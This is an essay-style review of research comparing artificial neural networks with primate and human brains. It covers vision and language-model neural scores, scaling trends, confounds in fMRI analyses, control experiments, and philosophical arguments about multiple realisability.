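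Researchers commonly measure recognition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On the recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex that Brain-Score uses, networks became better models of IT as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where they explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, the scores of the best-matching networks fell as accuracy rose.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings of neurons in monkeys looking at different places in natural images. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library on a version of ImageNet that five people had also completed. The networks matched human accuracy in 111 cases and exceeded it in four. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data were associated with better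 predictions among the less accurate networks, but no feature of design or training was associated with better predictions among the more accurate ones.

A third comparison, by Linsley and colleagues, suggests why. People playing an online game called ClickMe marked the parts of a picture that mattered most for recognising the object. The researchers compared maps of these marks with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The network that matched people best captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks captured much less, because they relied more on backgrounds, textures and even labels in the picture. When the researchers trained networks to use the features that people use, the networks predicted responses in IT better.

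Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, controlled more of the differences between networks by training over 600 of them themselves. They varied the design, the size and the number of training pictures, from one per category up to the full datasets. They scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether it confused the same objects as primates did in 240 test images. They then fitted curves to the scores, with *C* for the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

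behavioural score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

Both formulas subtract an amount that shrinks as *C* grows, so the behavioural score heads slowly towards 1 and the neural score towards 0.48.

| Operations used in training | Behavioural score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The behavioural score also covers only one kind of behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks were often no more similar to people on error consistency, a stricter measure.

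Some of Gokce and Schrimpf's results favour the contravariance principle. Training on handwritten digits, an easy task, hardly improved the neural score, while training on large and varied sets of photographs improved it a lot. Networks of different designs also ended up with similar scores, but these were less than half of the maximum.

That maximum is the noise ceiling, and another monkey's brain would not reach it either. The V4 and IT recordings in this study come from HvM, the dataset on which Nayebi found that models scored much closer to the similarity between monkeys' brains than to the noise ceiling. The neural scores may therefore have levelled off partly because the networks were nearing the limit set by differences between monkeys. That limit cannot explain the fall that Linsley and colleagues report, because it does not drop as networks improve.

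*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight datasets, including recordings from monkeys' neurons, human fMRI, and EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. Neural scores levelled off in all eight but did not fall, on average. Among networks trained to label pictures, the more accurate ones matched brains better, though the gains became smaller and smaller.

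As networks become more accurate, I think their similarity to the brain is more likely to level off than to fall. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and those networks differed in many ways besides accuracy. However, the 2026 result averages over brain areas and datasets, which could hide a fall in inferior temporal (IT) cortex alone.

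Gokce and colleagues also found that scores rose steadily as they added recordings for fitting the weighted sums, and for four of the datasets the fitted curves headed towards a perfect score. A low plateau is therefore partly due to the limited number of recordings.

They also trained some networks on brain recordings and ImageNet together. In one network this raised the average neural score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Four other networks showed the same trade-off. The effect is small, but its direction counts against the idea that improving accuracy is enough to make networks solve the task as the brain does.

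### Language models

For language, researchers compare networks mainly with the human language network, areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond much more to language than to music or arithmetic. Early results resembled those for vision. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain responses to sentences better, and that the strongest models explained nearly all the explainable variance. These figures should be treated with caution because the language data contain confounds.

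In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, through training. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers compared it with five sets of brain recordings at 34 points along the way. Neural scores stayed near those of an untrained model until about 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at about 8 billion, and then levelled off for the remaining 97 per cent of training.

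The neural scores rose as the models learned grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. The models' world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the scores had stopped rising. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the difference between how well a model predicts activity in the two hemispheres. This difference appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, when the model began to write well-formed prose, and did not follow its skill at mathematics or commonsense reasoning.

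This plateau is weaker evidence against the contravariance principle than the one in vision. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic, so those areas are probably not responsible for the skills the models kept improving at. A fairer test would check whether the later gains made the models more similar to other parts of the brain, as AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest.

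Model size matters less to neural scores than it once seemed to. Larger models have more units per layer that researchers can use to predict brain activity. When AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the neural score.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compared how well newer models predicted fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 14 billion, and both did better than models with about 1.5 billion. But the researchers gave every model at most the last 20 words of the story. The test therefore could not measure how well a large model follows a long narrative, so the study may understate the benefit of size.

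Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by storing their weights less precisely. Most compression methods made the models worse at grammar and at tracking connections between sentences, but the models still predicted brain activity about as well as before. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning.

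The two experiments suggest that a model can lose some linguistic skill and keep its neural score, but that it is hard to destroy the neural score without harming the skill. But training a model to be unlike a brain may damage much else in it, so the second experiment does not prove that brain-like representations caused the skill.

All these results concern a model's internal activity. A model's output can also predict how people process a sentence, through a quantity called surprisal. If a model gives a word the probability *p*, the word's surprisal is −log₂ *p*, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

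Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models from three families on two fMRI datasets. The better a model predicted words, the worse its surprisal fitted the brain data. Earlier studies had found the same for reading times. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, models' neural scores and their match to 180 people's reading times rose together early in training, but later moved in opposite directions in the larger models.

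### Why doing better than people gives a machine away

A likely reason for the surprisal results is that a large model has been trained on far more text than any person reads. It may assign a high probability to a rare name or technical term that makes a human reader pause. Its surprisal is then low where people slow down, which makes it a worse model of human reading.

The same thing happens with accuracy. Suppose people name 72 per cent of a set of altered pictures correctly, and an observer shows 20 of the pictures to an unknown system.

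- If the system gets 10 right, that result is about 9 times as probable from a network with 50 per cent accuracy as from a person.
- If it gets 19 right, the result is about 35 times as probable from a network with 95 per cent accuracy as from a person.
- A network with 72 per cent accuracy gives no clue in its total score, and the observer has to look at which pictures it gets wrong.

A network that improves from 50 to 72 per cent therefore becomes harder to tell from a person, but further improvement makes it easier to tell apart again. A plot of humanlikeness against performance should rise and then fall, even if nothing else about the networks changes. Similarly, Feather and colleagues cite the observation that advanced scientific topics can expose a machine in conversation, because it handles the jargon easily.

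A machine can hide its ability by making mistakes on purpose, as Turing expected, but this changes only its answers and leaves the process that found the right ones in place.

This also limits the contravariance principle. The zippering theorem assumes that the two systems' late layers already match. A network that names pictures people cannot name, or predicts words that surprise them, does not produce the same outputs as a person, so the theorem does not apply. The principle gives more reason to expect brain similarity in a network that does a hard task as people do, including their mistakes, than in one that does it better.

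## Does a high neural score show the same mechanism?

Researchers often treat a high neural score as evidence that a network works like the brain, and some have used it to draw conclusions about the brain's wiring. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites two cases. In 2019 Kar and colleagues argued that the object-recognition pathway uses recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier processing, partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons' responses better. In 2021 Nonaka and colleagues found that networks without branches or shortcuts between layers matched the brain better than networks with them, and concluded that plain feedforward connections matter there. Both may be right, since the brain has both kinds of connections, but both arguments depend on the assumption that a network with a higher score shares more of the brain's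 wiring.

If many mechanisms can earn the same neural score, the score has the same weakness as matching behaviour.

### Different networks, similar scores

Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision networks with human brain recordings. Networks with very different designs and training goals predicted the recordings about equally well when other factors were the same. According to Höfling and colleagues, the most consistent influence on prediction in that study was the variety of pictures a network had trained on.

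Han and colleagues found much the same in monkeys when they ran 15 networks through Brain-Score. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT, although some networks were convolutional and others were transformers. V1 was the only area where one family stood out, the VOneNets, whose designers had built known properties of V1 into them. A neural score can therefore reflect a closely copied mechanism, but it hardly separated the networks that differed in other ways.

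Networks with the same outputs can have quite different neural scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to alter a trained network while holding its outputs fixed. By pushing the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural ranking towards better or worse predictions of 168 recording sites in monkeys' IT, the researchers moved its score between 0.618 and 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.075 spread among the trained models they compared.

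The experiment supports the view that neural tests add something to behavioural ones, since the score changed while the answers stayed the same. It also makes a network's rank harder to explain. If one design scores 0.03 higher than another, a researcher cannot safely attribute the difference to the design, because changes that affect neither the design nor the answers can shift the score by three times as much.

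One reason for the ties may be that scores depend mostly on what nearly all trained networks have in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training pictures. Each dimension is a pattern of activity across a layer's units that varies in strength from picture to picture. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI recordings were those that recurred across networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

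This supports the idea that brains and networks converge on something. But Höfling and colleagues suggest that it may be a general-purpose description of natural scenes, which have strong statistical regularities that any visual system would pick up. Brains and networks could start from the same description and then recognise objects in different ways.

The features a network uses to produce its answer may also be hard to see in its activity. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, partly because those features are simpler. The activity of large language models, for example, mostly shows simple linear features, although the models also weakly represent many features that are more complicated. A weakly represented feature may be essential to the answer but contribute almost nothing to a similarity score.

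### Replacing the brain with a known network

When networks get the same neural score, either they are equally good models of the brain or the score cannot distinguish them. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew and tested whether the usual scores would identify that design.

They used six networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S has recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer is a fourth type that uses ordinary layers to mix information across the whole picture. In each test, 3,000 units from one layer of one network stood in for the brain's neurons. They then measured how well each of the six designs matched those units on the 3,200 pictures that Brain-Score uses for IT. The network with the same design as the stand-in brain had been trained from different random starting weights,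 except for MLP-Mixer, which was compared with an exact copy of itself.

This test was much easier than real neuroscience. The artificial neurons had no noise, the right design was always among the candidates, and the test used thousands of recording sites, while electrode studies usually use hundreds.

Under linear predictivity, the right design scored highest for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong design scored highest, and in other layers the right design's lead was not statistically significant. When ResNet18 stood in for the brain, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A researcher who trusted that score would have concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. Kar and colleagues had made the same kind of inference about monkeys.

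CKA did better and picked the right design every time, though some other designs scored nearly as high. The right design's lead grew when Han and colleagues included every unit in the layer, so better recording methods should help.

Scientists seldom expect their candidate models to include the brain's exact design, but they hope to learn something broader, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can make this distinction, using three networks as targets. They compared each target with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, excluding the target's own design. With CKA, the two families' scores did not differ significantly in 7 of the 18 layers of ResNet34, a convolutional target, or in 7 of the 24 layers of ViT-L/16, a transformer target. With linear predictivity, this was true of 6 layers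 in ResNet34 and 1 in ViT-L/16.

They conclude that features as basic as convolution play no significant role in the score. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since the families differed on average in most layers. But the scores of individual networks overlapped so much that a researcher who compared two or three from each family could easily pick the wrong family. Avitan and Golan found the same problem when they ran a similar test on human judgements.

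The pictures mattered too. To measure how clearly a test favours the right design, Han and colleagues calculated

identifiability = (score of right design − average score of wrong designs) / (score of right design + average score of wrong designs)

If the right design scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the result is the difference divided by the sum, 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. Realistic pictures gave higher values than the textures and noise that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. But the texture set was far smaller, 135 pictures against 3,000 or more, so its size may explain part of the gap.

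Their oddest finding is that AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, even though a monkey's visual cortex is not an AlexNet. If a model with the true design would score no higher than this, there is little room for a better model to score higher on linear predictivity.

### Does the score reward high dimensionality?

Some researchers suspect that linear predictivity favours networks whose activity varies in many independent ways, whatever the networks compute. They measure this variety as effective dimensionality. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of a layer's activity along its independent directions. A common measure, the participation ratio, is

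(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Suppose a layer varies equally along four directions, with a variance of 1 on each. The ratio of the squared sum of its variances to the sum of their squares is 16/4 = 4. For a layer with two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. A layer with many strong directions gives a fitted weighted sum more patterns to combine.

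Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) raised the worry that a high neural score may not show the same mechanism, in work on models of the entorhinal cortex, which helps animals track their location. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the problem in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024). Other researchers had reported that networks with higher dimensionality tended to better predict activity in the visual pathway for objects.

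Feather and colleagues answer with counterexamples. In Schaeffer's own results for the entorhinal cortex, a simple recurrent network predicted neurons well despite a low participation ratio. A study of human visual cortex using RSA found no general link between dimensionality and neural scores, and Feather and colleagues say the same of regression studies of current vision models. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* found that dimensionality correlated with scores but did not explain them. Feather and colleagues add that brains may need high dimensionality to support many kinds of behaviour, in which case it would not be a mistake for a score to reward it.

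Canatar and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that a regression score depends on how the network's variance spreads across directions and on whether those directions line up with the neurons' responses. A layer may vary strongly along fifty directions, but if the neurons respond to none of them, no weighted sum of them will predict the neurons. Scores therefore measure more than dimensionality. However, when Canatar and colleagues applied the theory to many vision networks, they found that several kinds of internal geometry led to equally good predictions, so a good score still does not show which geometry the brain has.

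### What language scores pick up

In language research, the brain recordings have caused more problems than the networks. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three datasets. On one dataset, GPT2-XL, an OpenAI language model, accounted for all of the explainable variance. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

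Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data. In the dataset on which GPT2-XL had scored very highly, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier researchers had shuffled all the sentences before setting some aside for testing, so the test set could contain the third sentence of a passage whose second and fourth sentences were in the training set. Scans taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading, so a model can predict one from its neighbours if it only identifies which sentences belong together.

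Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about the words. It only gives each passage its own pattern of numbers and makes neighbouring sentences similar. On the shuffled data, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL and accounted for about 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other. When they held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The two sets of layer scores had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

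Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and looked for the simplest features that could account for a model's neural score. For the untrained GPT2-XL, the number of words in the sentence and the sentence's position in its passage were enough. Adding the untrained network's activity to these two features did not improve the average prediction, and no single voxel's prediction improved significantly after correction for the number of voxels tested.

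A network with random weights can carry information about a sentence's position and length by accident. GPT2 adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position have somewhat similar activations. Length affects the activations because researchers add them up across the words of a sentence, and the nonlinear rule in GPT2's first layer makes them slightly positive on average. If each word contributes 0.1, a sentence of 8 words adds up to 0.8 and one of 16 words to 1.6, so a fitted weighted sum can recover the length.

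The trained network carried only a little more information than this. Sentence length, position and static word embeddings explained most of its score. A static embedding represents a word's meaning with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Information about sentence structure and which sense of a word the sentence used added a little.

A trained model's score reflects something real about language, since word meaning is part of language. But a model that stores word meanings and counts words would do nearly as well on this dataset, without predicting the next word or processing context as a transformer does. The score therefore gives little support to either conclusion that researchers had drawn from it.

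In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the work to more models, methods and datasets. They found that word position and the rate at which words arrive predicted these recordings about as well as trained language models did, and that how researchers extract activations can favour one class of model over another. They say that many studies avoid these mistakes. A referee of their preprint, in *Open reviews* (2025), also accepts that the shuffling was an error but ties it to "a particular thread of papers".

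Studies that avoid shuffling do not all reach the same conclusion, though most agree about the role of word meaning. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain areas in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither surprisal nor a measure of how much each layer compresses its information matched how the scores rose and fell across layers. This is evidence against prediction and compression as the main explanations. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reached its conclusion by giving models altered versions of sentences and predicting people's brain responses to the originals.

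The best evidence on the other side comes from *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, which reports that the correlations between models and fMRI data survive when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or change the similarity measure, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. This is a good reply to the claim that any large network would produce such correlations. It does not show that models and brains process sentences alike, because the correlations could come from word meanings, which every model trained on human text learns.

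*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter tests. A model had to beat strong controls, such as its own activations shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the story. It also had to reproduce how brain measurements relate to one another, depend on the specific mechanism proposed, and approach the similarity between human brains. None of the results met any of these four requirements. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons with controls began with a positive raw correlation, so the models hardly predicted these recordings even before the controls were applied. In one dataset, one person's brain also failed the second requirement as a model of another's, so a language model's failure on that test cannot show that it is unlike a brain.

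Vision researchers at least know the order of the main processing stages, from V1 to IT, and can check whether a network's layers follow it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody knows the corresponding stages for language well enough to set an agreed standard for a successful match.

### A tool or a model

Höfling and colleagues used the known layout of the visual system to build a stricter test. Of the 47 networks they compared, the 26 that did worst shared one design and had trained on the same indoor scenes for different tasks. The others had learned to name objects or actions, match pictures with captions, reconstruct three-dimensional scenes or predict missing parts of videos. The researchers counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best one's 95 per cent interval, and by this rule several quite different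 networks tied in most of the 19 visual areas.

The best networks had also reached brain–brain similarity in almost every area under linear predictivity, so another such score could not separate them. The new test uses the pattern of similarities that each area has with all the others. The researcher measures how similar one person's V1 activity is to each of the 19 areas in another person's brain. These 19 scores are V1's alignment pattern. She then does the same with a network layer in place of the first person's V1 and correlates the two patterns.

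In an invented example, suppose V1's similarity is 1.0 to itself, 0.7 to V4 and 0.2 to an area that responds to faces. Network A's similarity to the same three areas is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and network B's is 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Both networks score 0.8 on V1. But A's pattern across the three areas correlates with V1's at almost 1, and B's at only 0.14, because B resembles the face area as much as it resembles V1.

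In six areas, the patterns from people's brains resembled a map of the brain's physical connections, drawn from scans of 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict. No network reproduced the patterns as well as people's brains reproduced one another's. V-JEPA 2, which had scored highest overall on the ordinary measures, did especially badly. Höfling and colleagues found that, for most areas, few networks were level with the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

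The main analysis used RSA, and the supplementary material gives the results for linear predictivity. Some of the gap may also have causes other than visual processing. For instance, people watching the same clip tend to look at the same things at the same moments, and the networks made no eye movements.

Höfling and colleagues use the result to distinguish predictive tools, which only have to predict the brain's responses correctly, from models, which also have to do so in something like the brain's way. A tide table compiled from old harbour records is an excellent tool for a ship's captain, even though it leaves out the moon's gravity. Similarly, a network that predicts how a patient's neurons will respond can be useful in a brain–computer interface whatever its mechanism.

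They offer V1 as a test case. Neurons in higher areas respond to more complex features than neurons in V1, so a good model of V1 should not be able to predict higher areas with a simple weighted sum. Under linear predictivity, V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and the higher areas about equally well, which makes it look more like a tool than a model of V1.

The size of the scores also matters. One V-JEPA 2 network explained 16 per cent of the variance in V1 and 40 per cent in MST, an area that responds to motion, before any correction for noise. Höfling and colleagues argue there are many ways to match a brain poorly and few ways to match it closely. Very different mechanisms can therefore reach the same modest score, even if that score equals brain–brain similarity. They suggest that the higher estimate of that similarity, which predicts each person from the average of the others, may be a more meaningful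 target.

### Controlled experiments against prediction scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that better scores are the wrong goal, because the standard datasets do not test any hypothesis about why a network predicts well. The network may use features that the brain does not use but that correlate with the ones it does, as backgrounds correlate with kinds of object. Bowers and colleagues recommend ordinary psychological experiments, in which the researcher changes one thing, such as an object's texture, keeps the rest the same and observes the effect. They say that neural networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments.

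An average score can hide such a failure. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures includes 20 in which shape and texture point to different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network that classifies by texture, while people classify by shape, could be wrong on all 20 and still agree with people on 98 per cent of the set.

Feather and colleagues reply that controlled experiments are compatible with their test. Researchers can compare models with organisms on the results of an experiment, and use brain–brain similarity to see how large a difference to expect between individuals. Feather and colleagues accuse critics of skipping the comparison between individuals. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely by processing backgrounds. Feather and colleagues answer that IT also carries information unrelated to an object's category, so it may be correct for a network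 to use such information.

They also defend prediction as a goal in itself. A traditional experiment tests a few conditions, but an enormous number of variables might affect perception in the real world, and some may have no simple description. Earlier models that researchers designed by hand around understandable features consistently predicted neural responses less well. Once a network predicts well, researchers can also examine every computation in it, which they cannot do with a brain. Feather and colleagues compare the field today to engineering that comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

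The reply about compatibility is correct but involves a large concession. If a controlled experiment can serve as the measure, then the choice of stimuli determines what a pass means, and the large collections of photographs behind most published scores were not built to distinguish between hypotheses. Han and colleagues, who are not opposed to scoring, reach a similar view and recommend stimuli that different designs must handle differently. For example, a network that processes pictures through small local windows should show little interaction between distant parts of an image, whereas a densely connected one can show a lot.

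The point about hand-built models is stronger, because a simple explanation that predicts badly is a weak one. But the point supports keeping prediction as one requirement, and Bowers and colleagues can accept that while denying that prediction is enough.

### Driving and silencing the brain

A model faces a harder test when researchers use it to change brain activity. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, fitted a network to predict responses at recording sites in area V4 of monkeys. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels of an image until the network predicted the strongest possible response from a chosen site. Many of the resulting images looked like nothing in nature, and the sites responded more strongly to them than to natural pictures. The researchers could also raise one site's activity while holding others down, even when the sites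 responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, though their control was not perfect.

Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar for language in *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models*. They recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a model, based on a GPT network, that predicted how strongly the language areas would respond to each. They then used the model to find new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses, and these sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. All the sentences had six words, so the model could not have succeeded by tracking sentence length. When the researchers later looked for what the chosen sentences had in common, they found that surprisal and how well-formed a sentence is were major influences on the response.

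Success of this kind is better evidence than a high score on a fixed dataset. An accidental match between neighbouring scans cannot help a model choose a new sentence for a new person. The synthetic images were also very different from natural pictures, so a network that had learned only which features usually occur together would probably have failed on them. Experimenters now use such networks as "digital twins" to try out an intervention before applying it to a brain.

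Feather and colleagues conclude that a model that reliably predicts a system can also control it. The inference from control to mechanism is much weaker. A driver who knows how far to press the pedal for each speed can control a car without knowing whether it has a petrol engine or an electric motor. Likewise, two networks that predict the same responses to every image will yield the same images for controlling neural activity, even if they compute their predictions differently. Control experiments test how the recorded activity depends on the stimulus, but they don't show how the brain produces that activity.

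Researchers can narrow the set of candidate networks by using each one to design images that drive the same neurons. The network whose images work best is the better guide to those neurons. The test separates two networks more clearly if researchers pick images for which one predicts a strong response and the other a weak one, as in the controversial stimuli that Golan and colleagues made for behaviour.

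Testing for a shared mechanism requires intervening on internal processes. One way is to alter the network, as *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* did by training language models to predict brain activity badly. The models' language skill fell as a result, which shows something about them but not whether the brain works in the same way.

The more direct experiment interferes with both the brain and the network. A researcher could temporarily silence a patch of a monkey's IT and record which pictures the animal then gets wrong, then switch off the network units that best match that patch and test the network on the same pictures. If those units play the same role as the patch, the monkey and the network should get the same pictures wrong. If the network uses them for something else, it would get different pictures wrong, even if its activity had matched every earlier recording.

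## Is the human brain the right standard for intelligence?

Showing that a network works like a monkey's brain would not settle whether it is intelligent, and a network that works differently might still be intelligent. Anyone who judges intelligence by similarity to the brain has to explain why an intelligent system should work like a human brain.

### The case for the brain as reference

Feather and colleagues offer the NeuroAI Turing test mainly as a standard for models of the brain, but they also recommend it to the wider science of intelligence. Laid out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

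1. Nobody has an agreed theory of intelligence, so a test for it has to start from an accepted example.
2. The brain is the only example that everyone accepts.
3. So researchers should measure artificial systems against the brain, in their internal representations as well as their behaviour.

The first step is reasonable. Physicists fixed their temperature scales on freezing and boiling water before they had a good theory of heat.

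Everyone accepts that people are intelligent, and they accepted it long before anyone knew what brains did, because of what people said and made. Brains matter here because they produce that behaviour, so behaviour comes before the brain as a standard for intelligence.

The human brain is an accepted example of intelligence. This shows that something with all of its features is intelligent, but not which features matter. If candles were the only lamps anyone had seen, a test that required a flame would reject the light bulb. Feather and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing a model with several brains, since a feature that varies from one intelligent person to the next cannot be essential to intelligence. But features that all human brains share need not be essential. People share many of them because they have the same ancestors and the same kind of body.

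Feather and colleagues treat the brain as a reference point, not as the best possible design, and they expect artificial systems to surpass it. Their claim that matching it is "a necessary step before we can surpass it" is harder to defend. By their own account, a machine with superhuman abilities is easy to tell from a person and so does not count as brain-like. It would fail their test because of its abilities, so failing does not show a lack of intelligence. Passing could at most be a sufficient condition for intelligence, as in Turing's test.

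### Can the same capacity have different machinery?

The standard argument against requiring a brain-like interior is multiple realisability, the idea behind Block's intelligent Martians. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) used it against philosophers who held that pain is a state of the brain, as water is H₂O. They would have to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.

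Putnam admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same state more than once. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, though they evolved from different kinds of cells. But the philosophers he was criticising held that every psychological state is a brain state, so a single exception would refute them. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that hunger, for example, has a different physical basis in an octopus than in a mammal.

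Putnam proposed that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates this with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first state, a dime (ten cents) produces a Coke, while a nickel (five cents) produces nothing and moves the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. An engineer could build the machine from cogs, circuits or anything else that follows this pattern. Nobody thinks the machine has desires, but functionalists hold that a far more complicated pattern of the same sort would amount to a mind.

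Putnam's argument does not apply directly to the neural-alignment criterion, because Feather and colleagues compare patterns of activity and ignore chemistry, so a silicon network can pass their test. A similar objection applies to algorithms, since two systems with the same capacity might use different ones, as when one child adds in columns and another counts on her fingers. Putnam thought that similar behaviour gives some reason to expect similar functional organisation, but much less reason to expect similar physical details.

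In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997, expanded in 1999) doubted that nature contains the variety Putnam expected. They pointed out that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what the areas do, and by comparing species. Korbinian Brodmann, who drew the best-known map of the cortex, studied 55 species and gave matching areas the same number in all of them. Researchers routinely average brain scans from different people, which would leave no visible pattern if individual brains differed as much as Putnam's thesis suggests.

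Bechtel and Mundale also think Putnam's example compares minds and brains at different levels of detail. If "hunger" means only a state that makes an animal look for food, human and octopus hunger are the same, and at that level of detail their brain states may be the same too. If the comparison covers chemistry and cell types, the brain states differ, but so does the hunger, since people and octopuses seek different foods in different ways. They expect minds and brains to correspond when both are described at the same level of detail.

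Comparisons between networks and brains also depend on how fine the measures are. If a network and a person both name 72 per cent of a set of pictures correctly, they match on a coarse measure of behaviour. Soft matching of single units is a fine measure of what happens inside. A researcher who used only these two measures would report that the network and the person had the same ability but different internal mechanisms. Error consistency, a finer measure of behaviour that tests whether they make mistakes on the same pictures, often shows that their abilities differ somewhat too.

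Most of Bechtel and Mundale's evidence comes from related species. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to them, argues that traits inherited from a common ancestor are the wrong evidence. Monkeys and people have similar visual areas because they descend from the same primates. Only traits that evolved separately can show whether a capacity tends to need the same mechanism. Artificial networks share no ancestor with us, which makes them a better test, though language models are not fully independent because they learn from human writing.

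The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that genuine cases of multiple realisation exist but are rarer than Putnam supposed. In The Brains Blog's *The Multiple Realization Book*, which summarises their book of that name, they require two things to be the same kind under one classification and different kinds under another. The two must also differ in whatever makes them the same kind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* explains this with corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew and a two-lever one remove corks by different mechanisms, so they are two realisations of a corkscrew. Steel and aluminium versions of the same design are not, because the difference in metal is not relevant.

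Some famous examples look weaker under this sort of scrutiny. Experimenters rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. Sceptics reply, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro, however, accept the eyes of insects and mammals as a real case, according to the BJPS Review of Books.

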